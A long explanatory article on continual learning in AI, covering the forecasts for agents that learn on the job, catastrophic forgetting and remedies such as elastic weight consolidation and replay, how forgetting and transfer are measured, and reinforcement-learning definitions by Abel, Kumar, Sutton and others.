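A software fault forced the harness to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context. The researchers saw no difference in the quality of the papers or in the kinds of failure, although the agent with 14 resets received the lower score. Two runs on different questions are limited evidence, but they give little sign that lost context was the main problem. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models could write down lessons from a complex board game but still had not improved after 30 trials.

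The study is small, with two pilot runs, the two main runs and a further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The GPT-5.6 Sol run reproduced most of the failures but used up its budget in just over two days. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had already said publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Team members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or were stuck on their first ideas. So the study is good evidence of a gap between these agents and experienced researchers, but it cannot show how much of that gap the agents would close by accumulating experience.

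### Productivity without higher earnings

In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 executives, 80 per cent said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said that it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings, essentially unchanged from the year before. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports these results in an article about a start-up that wants to close this gap between productivity and earnings. The article attributes the gap to unwritten expertise and models that do not keep learning, much as Patel does.

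The flat figure fits the bottleneck claim, because a year of better models did not increase the share of organisations reporting a benefit, but other explanations fit just as well. An employee who finishes a report in half the time adds nothing to earnings if the firm has no use for the hours saved. Companies also pay for the models and for people to check their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the limiting step at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much of the code. An agent with years of experience might need less checking, but so might a more reliable agent with no experience.

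The survey cannot separate these causes. A better test would check whether firms whose agents retain what they learn report an effect on earnings more often than similar firms whose agents do not. Devotion's product is meant to learn how an organisation works and use that knowledge to improve prompts before they reach another company's model. The start-up therefore has an interest in the diagnosis, but its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, sees the problem primarily as a question of how companies design and deploy AI systems, not necessarily as a fundamental limitation of current models.

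### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Several people have made forecasts about continual learning that are specific enough to check. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer quotes this remark and a bolder forecast by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel gave even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032, and predicted that 2026 would bring the first products that companies would call continual learning.

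Some products already fit Patel's description for 2026. In November, Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million for a platform based on continual learning. A customer chooses a model with openly available weights and connects the platform to its work applications. The platform collects data on how well the model performs and retrains it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey and the finance company Rogo use it to train models to analyse contracts and value businesses. Trajectory's founders say that people keep control of the training. Its competitors include Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute.

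Trajectory's customers and investors are evidence of demand, and its platform shows that a company can sell retraining on feedback from work. None of this shows that a model retrained this way learns a job as a person does. To establish that, Trajectory would have to show how much a model improves over months of use and whether it gets worse at anything else. A model that gets better at one firm's contracts may still need separate training for the next new task, as the biologist's model did.

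Patel's date of 2032 is too far off to judge, but an earlier test may be possible. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher model by March 2028. If that model could carry out whole projects with fixed weights and no record of earlier projects, the claim that continual learning is necessary would be much harder to defend. Patel would have a better case if the model needed constant updates from its own research.

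Whether Douglas's forecast for 2026 was right depends on what continual learning means, and the remarks that Transformer quotes from him and Amodei do not define it. If the term includes any lasting improvement from past work, a coding agent that saves a correction in its notes and follows it the next week is already learning continually, and the forecast looks at least partly right. If the model's weights must change, notes do not count but Trajectory's retraining does, even though people set it up and supervise it. If the term means learning a job as well as a person does, neither a saved note nor a retraining service shows that anyone has solved continual learning.

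## The older definition: learning tasks in sequence without forgetting

The term "continual learning" was in technical use long before people complained that AI agents forget what they learn at work. It meant training a neural network on one task after another while keeping it good at all of them. The main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, and much of the field grew out of attempts to prevent it.

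### The sums a network forgot

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that add one to a digit, then on sums that add two. Robert French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) that the later training destroyed what the network had learned about adding one. McCloskey and Cohen saw the same abrupt loss when they imitated a classic experiment on human memory more closely, and Roger Ratcliff found it in networks of various types.

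Even a little training on new data made networks forget much more of their old tasks than researchers had expected. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting catastrophic because it was so much worse than what people experience.

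In the 1990s, some groups tried to reduce forgetting by making a network use different units for different items, and others had it rehearse old examples. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a proposal by Hetherington to train the network beforehand on a large body of similar items, an early form of pre-training. In 2013, two groups showed that the deep networks then becoming popular still had this problem, and the number of studies grew quickly afterwards.

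### From growing skill to retention

Some researchers in the 1990s wanted learning systems to do much more than avoid forgetting. In 1995, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell wrote about lifelong learning, in which a robot faces many tasks over its life and uses what it learned from earlier tasks to learn later ones more easily.

A year before, Mark Ring's doctoral dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994), had defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". The agent learns increasingly complicated skills by building on those it already has. Ring built such an agent, CHILD, whose network grew new units as it learned. After solving one task, CHILD could transfer its skills to a similar but harder one and so learn it faster. Ring's *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning* (2005) restated the aim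 as an agent that keeps getting better at earning reward in a complex, changing world.

Forgetting matters in Ring's account because an agent can't build on a skill it has lost. In later deep learning work, avoiding forgetting became the goal itself. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), an influential paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defined continual learning as "the ability to learn consecutive tasks without forgetting how to perform previously trained tasks". If a network learned ten unrelated games and could still play all of them, but no game had helped it learn another, it would satisfy this definition but not Ring's.

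The field narrowed mainly in what its experiments measured. Researchers were still interested in transfer, which is how learning one task helps or harms performance on another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked whether their network reused weights between tasks and found that it did. But Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, observed that most work on task sequences reported only the average performance across all tasks, which does not show whether any task helped with another.

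### The formal problem

In the usual version of the problem, tasks 1 to K arrive in order. Each task k has its own training data and a loss L_k(θ), a number that is higher the worse a network with weights θ does on that task. While the network trains on task k, it can use that task's data but little or none of the data from tasks 1 to k − 1. After each task, its weights should keep the sum

L_1(θ) + L_2(θ) + … + L_k(θ)

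as low as possible, although most of the data needed to calculate this sum are no longer available.

This restriction makes the problem hard. A network that forgets task A when it later trains on task B can usually learn both if all the data is available at once and training mixes the tasks, so forgetting does not show that the network lacks the capacity for both.

### Why new training overwrites old learning

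A network learns by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a short distance the other way. During training on task B, a step of size η changes the weights from θ to

θ − η∇L_B(θ).

Task A does not appear in this formula. For a small step, the loss on task A changes by roughly −η(∇L_A · ∇L_B), where the dot is the dot product. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the network gets better at both tasks. The network gets worse at task A if the gradients point in opposing directions, because the product is then negative.

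Just after the network has learned task A, that task's gradient is close to zero, so the first steps toward task B do little harm to performance on A. But the harm grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. It also depends on which weights move, because task A may rely heavily on some and barely use others. Since all the tasks share one set of weights, the network can apply what it learned on one task to another, but training on a new task can also damage old skills.

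Training longer on each task can make the forgetting worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through each version's data, the network's final average accuracy was 53 per cent. After five passes it was 43 per cent. When they shuffled all the versions together instead, the extra passes raised accuracy from 83 to 89 per cent.

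A network could avoid forgetting by never changing its weights, but then it could not learn anything new. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability is how well a system keeps earlier abilities while it learns new ones, and plasticity is how well it can still learn new things. Protecting old skills usually reduces plasticity somewhat. A network can also lose plasticity just from training for a long time, which matters more in the reinforcement learning definition.

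### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed to protect each weight in proportion to how much the old task depends on it. They called the method elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, and took the idea from evidence that the brains of mice stabilise some connections after learning a skill. A large network has many combinations of weights that solve any one task, so there is probably a solution to task B close to the one it found for task A. EWC looks for it by minimising

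L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)².

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B, and the second is the penalty. In the penalty, aᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much task A depends on that weight. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

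Fᵢ comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information. Near the solution to task A, it approximates how sharply that task's loss curves upward as the weight changes, and calculating it takes little computation even for a large network. To limit the computation, EWC treats each weight separately and ignores how weights act in combination.

An example with two weights shows the effect. Suppose both weights are 0 after training on task A, which depends heavily on the first weight (F = 10) and hardly at all on the second (F = 0.1). Moving them to w₁ and w₂ adds ½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²) to task A's loss. Task B's loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 2.

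- Ordinary training moves both weights equally and stops at 1 and 1. This solves task B but adds 5.05 to the loss on task A.
- With EWC and λ = 1, training stops at about 0.02 and 1.89. Task B's loss falls from 4 to 0.01, and task A's rises by only 0.18.
- With equally stiff springs (F = 10 for both), each weight stops at about 0.29. Task B's loss is still 2.04, so the network has learned it only in part.

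Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They made new tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, by choosing a different scrambled pixel order for each task and applying it to every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equal penalties kept it from learning the later ones properly, and with EWC it did well on both.

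They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, scored so that human-level play in all ten would earn 10 points. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, the agent learned several, but scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The penalty was one part of a larger system, which also had a module for recognising the current game, separate stores of recent experience for each game and a small number of game-specific weights. The researchers' tests suggested that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

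Others have confirmed that EWC helps, though sometimes only a little. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested it on scrambled and rotated digits in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Networks trained with EWC forgot significantly less than those trained the ordinary way but were slightly worse at learning new tasks, as the stability-plasticity dilemma would suggest. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test with rotated digits, EWC reached an average accuracy of 55 per cent after one pass, against 53 for ordinary training, and 61 per cent after five passes, against 43. They were proposing a rival method, which used stored examples and reached 86 per cent after one pass and 89 after five.

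### Replay

The other standard remedy is replay, which mixes examples from old tasks into the training for a new one. The network then minimises its combined loss on the new and replayed examples, which is much closer to training on all the tasks together.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of old examples would have to grow with each new task. But replay often needs only a small store because, as van de Ven and colleagues explain in their 2024 review, learning something usually takes more data than not forgetting it afterwards. Replay also requires more computing, since the network keeps training on old material.

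Some methods avoid storing examples by training a second model to generate imitations of them. This works well for simple images, but complicated ones are hard to imitate well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory, stores real examples. Before each step, it checks whether the step would raise the loss on the stored examples from any old task. If so, it takes the closest step that would not.

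### Whether the network knows which task it faces

Two experiments with the same images can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what the researchers tell the network during the test. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios. Suppose a network learns the digits in five pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Afterwards it sees a handwritten 3.

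In **task-incremental learning**, the network is told that the image comes from the second pair and only has to choose between 2 and 3. In **domain-incremental learning**, it is not told the pair and only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. With the pairs in this order, that means deciding whether the digit is even or odd. In **class-incremental learning**, it has to identify which of the ten digits the image shows.

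The researchers tested several methods in all three scenarios, with the digits paired at random. The table gives the average final accuracy in per cent. Replay could store 100 of the roughly 6,000 images of each digit.

| Scenario | Ordinary training | EWC | Replay | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
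| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 20.6 | 88.8 | 98.2 |

EWC does almost perfectly in the first scenario but fails in the last, scoring 20.6 per cent, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten digits. The researchers suspect it fails because the network never sees digits from different pairs together, so it can learn to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3 without learning to tell 1 from 2. Replay lets the network compare digits from different pairs by training it on old and new images together, which protecting old weights does not do.

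Replay also had limits on harder images. When 100 kinds of object were split into ten groups, it reached 37.6 per cent accuracy in the class-incremental scenario, compared with 49.8 per cent for a network trained on everything at once. EWC reached 8.2 per cent, barely above the 7.7 per cent for ordinary training on one group after another.

The high scores in the task-incremental scenario are less impressive than they look. When the task is always identified, a single network can be replaced by a set of small networks, one for each task, which cannot forget because they share no weights. On the digits, separate networks with the same total size scored 99.6 per cent, slightly better than either EWC or replay. A shared network is worth having in this scenario only if learning one task helps it with another, or if it does the same work with fewer resources. Most of the methods tested did not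 beat the separate networks.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced a standard way to measure both. After the network finishes each task, the researchers test it on all tasks, including those it has not trained on yet. Suppose it learns tasks A, B and C in that order, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Tested | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
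| After training on A | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| After training on B | 70 | 88 | 15 |
| After training on C | 60 | 75 | 85 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three measures in terms of R(i, j), the accuracy on task j after training on task i; b(j), the accuracy of an untrained network on task j; and T, the number of tasks.

**Final average accuracy** is the mean of the last row, or (1/T) Σ R(T, j) over all tasks. Here it is (60 + 75 + 85) / 3 = 73.3.

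**Backward transfer** is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between when the network learned each one and the end of training. The formula is (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over every task except the last. Accuracy fell from 90 to 60 on task A and from 88 to 75 on task B, so backward transfer is (−30 − 13) / 2 = −21.5. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones, which is hard to achieve with neural networks.

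**Forward transfer** is the average amount that training on earlier tasks raised the network's score on later ones before it trained on them. The formula is (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)] over every task except the first, where b(j) is an untrained network's score on task j. Just before training on each task, the network scored 20 on task B and 15 on task C. An untrained network scored 10 on each, so forward transfer is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5.

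Networks with the same average score can fail in different ways. The 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues compares two networks that both average 50 across two tasks. One scores 0 on the first task and 100 on the second because it has forgotten the first, while the other scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second because it never learned the second.

Forward transfer also fails to capture what Ring wanted, because it measures a network's score on a task before training on it, not how quickly the network learns once training starts. Earlier tasks might not raise the network's initial score on task C, yet still let it master C with a tenth of the usual examples. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often during training, which would produce a learning curve for each task. To tell whether the earlier tasks had helped, researchers would also need to compare the curve for task C with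 that of a network that started with C.

Other papers use the same names for different calculations, so readers can compare figures between papers only after checking the formulas. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which presents a test with real-world images, defines backward transfer as the average of all scores on earlier tasks, without subtracting anything. For the table above, this gives (70 + 60 + 75) / 3 = 68.3 instead of −21.5. It defines forward transfer as the average of all scores on later tasks, which gives 15 instead of 7.5.

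### Criticism from within the field

Some of the strongest criticism of the field comes from the people who built it. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi, van de Ven, Pascanu and colleagues (2023) examined 77 papers on the subject from four leading conferences. All but three papers restricted how many old examples a method could store, and most of the methods stored few or none. More than half of the papers did not mention how much computation their methods needed.

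In industry, by contrast, computing is often a tighter constraint than storage. A company that trained a model usually still has the data, and storing it costs little compared with training. When new data arrive, common practice is to retrain the model from scratch on everything, which for large models can take the equivalent of one graphics processor running for more than 10,000 days. Such a company would benefit from a method that stored every example and greatly reduced the computing, but that method would exceed the memory limits in the standard benchmarks.

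Memory limits are realistic in other cases. Verwimp and colleagues discuss a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images of people's homes to the manufacturer for training. A robot that learned inside the home would keep those images private but would have to work with little memory and computing power. Verwimp and colleagues complain that the field treats this kind of limit as the normal case.

*Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the tasks used in most continual learning papers. Most papers divide a collection of labelled images into groups of classes and present the groups one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is simple and easy to reproduce, but doubt that methods designed for it will work elsewhere.

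One of their examples is a robot that pushes boxes whose contents it can't see. The right way to push depends on where the mass lies, which varies continuously from box to box. Because there is no clear boundary between tasks, a method that acts at such boundaries, as EWC does when it calculates the importance of each network weight, has no obvious time to act. The robot may also have learned a poor technique from a few unusual boxes. Keeping that technique would prevent it from improving, so some forgetting is desirable.

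Another example is the strategy game StarCraft II. A player can win within minutes by sending a swarm of cheap units into an undefended base, so good players arrange their buildings to block the entrance. Because everyone guards against the attack, it rarely happens in games between good players. A replay store of typical games might contain almost no examples of it, yet a player has to remember that it is possible. People remember such a principle without keeping many examples of it.

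These cases show how existing methods could fail, but not how often they do. They still undermine the assumption that a method that keeps a system from forgetting image classes will also keep it from forgetting whatever else it needs to learn.

### What carries over to agents

As the older definition assumes, new learning can damage old skills, and the only way to find out is to test those skills again. The restriction on old data is also realistic for some agents, because a customer may refuse to let a developer keep confidential records for replay, or may require the developer to delete them when a contract ends.

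But the definition treats any decline on an earlier task as a failure, even when the work has changed. When the firm in the bookkeeping example gives up its warehouse, its agent should stop splitting the cleaning company's invoices. If the test for month one still counted the 60–40 split as correct, backward transfer would fall because the agent had correctly adapted. Verwimp and colleagues describe a similar result for a language model trained on news up to 2017. Updating it with articles from 2018 and 2019 made it about 10 per cent better at predicting text from those years and about 5 per cent worse on earlier ones. The update made the model worse overall when all years were weighted equally, but someone who wanted a model for current news would have preferred the updated version.

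An agent can also easily get a good backward transfer score without learning. An agent with fixed weights and no notes would do equally well on the first month's accounts in month one and month six, apart from random variation. Its backward transfer would be zero, far better than the −21.5 in the worked example, even if the bookkeeper had to repeat the same corrections every month.

Ring's definition is closer to what Patel found missing, steady improvement with practice. To test an accounting agent for this, one could give it a new client after it had worked for ten others and see whether it needed fewer corrections than it had with the first. An agent could remember every rule for all ten clients and still need as many corrections with the new client as it had with the first.

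## The reinforcement learning definition: agents that never stop learning

Ring worked on reinforcement learning, and researchers in that field have since precisely defined his idea of learning that never ends. A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Researchers usually treat this process as a search for a solution, so the agent can stop learning once it finds one. For example, an agent that has mastered the board game Go can stop because the rules will never change.

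In the short version of their definition, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual "if the best agents never stop learning". Earlier work had focused on the environment. For instance, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, classified problems by how much of the environment changes and what drives the change. Abel and colleagues' definition depends on the best agents instead, so to make it precise they first have to define what it means for an agent to stop learning.

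### An agent as a search over behaviours

Abel and colleagues describe an agent purely by how it behaves. Its history h is everything it has done and observed so far, and the agent is a rule λ that turns each history into probabilities for the next action. This description leaves out weights, notes and other machinery inside the agent.

The next part of the definition is a set of behaviours, called a basis. For an agent in a maze, each member might be a plan that gives a move for every square. A learning rule σ picks one member after each new experience. If the agent always acts as the chosen member would, so that λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history that can occur, the basis "generates" the agent. One can then see the agent as searching through the basis, following one plan and then another as its experience grows. For a neural network, the basis could be all possible settings of the weights,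 with gradient descent as the learning rule.

The search stops if, after some history, the agent behaves exactly like one member of the basis forever. An agent whose search can never stop is a **continual learning agent** relative to that basis. A **continual reinforcement learning problem** is one in which all the best agents available to the designer are continual learning agents.

### A maze that changes without warning

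One of the paper's two examples is a grid with ten layouts of walls and rewards. The layout has a 0.1 per cent chance of switching at every step, so each lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent can see which square it is on but not which layout is active, and the best plan for one layout is not the best for the next. Each plan in the basis takes the move it rates highest 85 per cent of the time and a random move otherwise.

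Whichever plan an agent settles on, the layout will eventually switch to one where a different plan would get more reward. The best agents therefore never settle on a plan, which makes the problem continual.

Abel and colleagues checked this with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates how much reward each move from each square will lead to. After each move, the agent closes a fraction α, called the step size, of the gap between its estimate and the value implied by its latest experience. One version kept the step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero, so that the agent stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average.

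Suppose a new wall changes the value of a move. If the step size α is 0.1, ten more tries move the estimate 65 per cent of the way to its new value (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If α has already fallen to 0.001, they move it only 1 per cent of the way.

A maze that never changes is not a continual reinforcement learning problem, because one plan in the basis is the best, and an agent that finds it and sticks to it does as well as any other agent. If the rewards vary by chance, a constant step size even hurts the agent, because a few unlucky results can make it abandon the best plan.

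The other example applies the definition to labelling images. The problem is continual only if the data change so much that no single way of labelling them stays the best. Learning the ten digits in pairs is a standard experiment under the older definition, but it is not a continual problem by this test, because the correct label for each digit never changes. An agent that has learned all ten digits can stop learning.

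### How much depends on the choice of basis

In the maze example, an agent with enough memory could learn the best plan for each of the ten layouts once. After that, it would only need to work out which layout it was in from the walls it bumped into. It would still count as a continual learning agent because it never settles on one plan, although most people would say it had finished learning. If the basis included "recognise the layout, then follow its plan" as a single behaviour, the same agent would count as having stopped learning.

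Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They suspect that any definition involving learning and convergence must rest on some arbitrary reference point. But they argue that the choice of basis is more constrained in practice, because designers can build only networks of a certain size and train them only with certain algorithms.

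That is a fair defence for a network that learns by changing its weights, but language model agents have several plausible bases. The bookkeeping agent, for example, has fixed weights but revises its notes every month. If each member of the basis is a setting of the weights, the agent stopped learning before it started work, but if each member is a version of the notes, it is still learning.

The definition is also hard to use as a test of an agent. An agent that switches forever between two bad plans counts as a continual learning agent, so an agent can meet the definition without getting better. Trials can't show that an agent will never stop learning, because one that is still changing after six months may settle in the seventh. Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent ever stops. The definition is more useful for classifying the problem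 an agent faces than for judging the agent.

### Limited computation and a lifetime's reward

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, offer a version that gives each agent a score. They ask for the agent with the highest average reward over an unlimited lifetime,

lim inf (T → ∞) of E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T],

subject to a limit on how much computation it may use at each step. R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards, and E means the expected value. The "lim inf" is a technical precaution for averages that keep oscillating.

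Average reward replaces separate scores for forgetting, transfer and speed of learning. Kumar and colleagues object to separate scores because nobody knows how much each should count. With average reward, forgetting a skill counts against the agent by exactly the reward it later loses without that skill. The accounting agent without notes, which had a backward transfer of zero, would score badly because it would lose reward every month by repeating the same mistake.

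Because its computing power and memory are limited, an agent may have to give up old knowledge to make room for new. If both were unlimited, it could store its whole history and retrain from scratch after every new piece of data, and would suffer neither catastrophic forgetting nor a loss of plasticity.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large agent can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a small agent has room for only one, so it does best to relearn the current season's pattern whenever the season changes.

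Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the agent predicts whether the price will rise or fall. It is right 95 per cent of the time when it knows the season's pattern and 50 per cent when it does not. Each season lasts 180 days, and the agent takes 20 days to learn a pattern.

| Agent | Summer accuracy | Winter accuracy | Yearly average | Summer accuracy lost by the end of winter |
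|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, keeps the summer pattern | 95 | 50 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Small, relearns each season | 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Large, keeps both patterns | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The small agent that relearns has completely forgotten summer by the end of winter, which the older definition would count as catastrophic. Yet over the year it is right far more often than the small agent that forgets nothing. If seasons lasted less than 40 days, however, it would spend so much time relearning that it would do better to keep one pattern.

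Kumar and colleagues found something similar with a version of the scrambled-digit tasks from the EWC experiments in which the labels also changed from task to task, so every 3 might be labeled a 5. The first task came back every second turn, while the others appeared only once. Each agent's score was its average accuracy on the images as they arrived. They separately tested how much the agents had forgotten about one of the tasks that appeared only once, but this did not count toward the score.

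An agent that stored 1,000 past examples forgot the one-off tasks much faster than an agent with room for a million, but their average accuracy was similar. Another agent wiped its network and its stored examples after every task. When each task lasted 2,000 steps, it did worse than an agent that kept everything, but when tasks lasted 20,000 steps, it did nearly as well, because relearning took up only a small part of each task.

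Under this design, the agent lost little by forgetting, because shuffling both pixels and labels meant that learning one task helped little with another. In most jobs, old knowledge helps with new work. The agent also wiped its memory exactly when the task changed, but an agent at work would rarely know when its task had changed.

One weakness of average reward over an unlimited lifetime is that no finite period affects it. If two agents are identical except that one performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps, they get the same score. Kumar and colleagues expect this to matter less when the environment keeps changing, because a slow learner then loses reward after every change. A firm would still care about the first 10,000 steps, so it would have to measure average reward over the months it uses the agent.

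### The big world hypothesis

The small agent in the electricity example could stop relearning if someone gave it a bigger computer. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that for many problems no computer will be big enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision-making problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They explain the reasoning in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*:

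1. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents.
2. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and severe ones.
3. Its approximation should fit the part of the world it is in, at the expense of parts it is not in.
4. It keeps encountering new parts, so it has to keep revising the approximation.

The first premise holds even with better hardware. Javed points out that two of the largest systems in the world could not model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes this idea as a problem in which the agent is part of its environment, so it is limited however large its capacity.

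The first premise is hard to deny, but an agent needs to understand only the part of the world that matters for its job. For example, it can split the cleaning company's invoices without knowing what the cleaners are thinking. The third premise requires that similar experiences come close together in time, as the days of one season do. If summer and winter days arrived in random order, adapting to the current season would help the agent little. The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended jobs in which an employee works on one project or with one client for months before moving to another.

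*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If that is right, training on a wide enough range of simulated worlds might teach an agent whatever underlies all of them. The agent could then act well in the real world without further learning.

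Sutton made a related case in a 2025 essay on what he and David Silver, his co-author and the leader of DeepMind's work on Go, called the era of experience. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites the essay for the claim that models cannot get beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver left Google DeepMind in January to start Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes as focused on learning from experience in real time.

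Sutton rejects the term continual learning because he considers all learning continual, and he thinks the adjective is needed only because of the recent habit of freezing models. He calls language models an amazing breakthrough but estimates that using language skilfully makes up only 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. The two founders described these hopes to a venture capital firm with which they had discussed investment that same day.

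### Whether the weights have to change

In the interview, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital objected that today's assistants already remember things about their users and learn in context. Sutton answered that their weights never change. Javed accepted that some knowledge can stay in the context, but said the weights must be able to change too. He gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

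The example shows that people can revise something basic after decades of relying on it. A language model might not have to change its weights to do the same if it has already trained on many ways of doing the task and only needs to recognise which one applies.

The formal definitions do not support Sutton's insistence that an agent must keep changing its weights. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule that maps histories to actions, and a model with fixed weights can follow a rule that responds to everything in its history. In the changing maze, such a model could identify the layout from a few moves and switch to the right plan, and no other agent would do better.

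Kumar and colleagues call what an agent carries from one step to the next its state, which includes stored examples as well as weights. In principle an external memory can grow without limit, but searching a larger one takes more computation. An agent with limited computation therefore still has to choose what to keep and look up.

Under these definitions, a large pretrained model with good notes could learn continually without changing its weights. How well current models adapt through context is a separate, empirical question. The objection is weakest when the new work needs a skill that the model's training did not cover and that can't be explained in a few pages. Javed mentions a drone that must navigate by echolocation. Written notes would probably help it very little.

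### When a network can no longer learn

If the weights must keep changing, the network has to remain able to learn from new data after years of training. Neural networks can lose this ability, called plasticity. Kumar and colleagues observed this loss when they repeated the scrambled-digit experiment with smaller networks, which need less computation. Their original network had 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and they also tried 100, 25 and 10 units per layer. Each task lasted 20,000 steps.

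As the networks got smaller, the agent that erased everything it had learned after each task began to outperform the agent that kept everything. With 10 units per layer, the agent that kept everything became less accurate over successive tasks. It could not both retain what it had learned and keep up with new data, while the agent that started over continued to learn as well as before.

Sutton attributes the problem to networks getting random weights only once, before training starts. This randomness gives the network a variety of units that training can shape into something useful, but ordinary training gradually uses it up. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, trains a network in the usual way but also keeps adding new units with random weights. Training then tests whether each new unit is useful.

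Sutton thinks a network also needs a separate step size for every weight, and the network would have to learn these step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would alter only a few weights and leave old knowledge intact. He says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with both techniques. Oak Lab hopes to show this over the next couple of years. Javed says nobody could simply apply the methods to an existing language model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning of its training. A developer would have to train a new foundation model to find out whether the methods work at that scale.

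Large models may forget less and stay more plastic, as larger networks did in earlier experiments that Kumar and colleagues cite, some of them by Dohare. Kumar and colleagues did find a decline over time in their own experiment, but it used a network with just 10 units per layer and tasks that replaced every pixel position and label at once. A firm's suppliers and budgets change a few at a time, which should strain a network less, although that experiment did not test gradual change.

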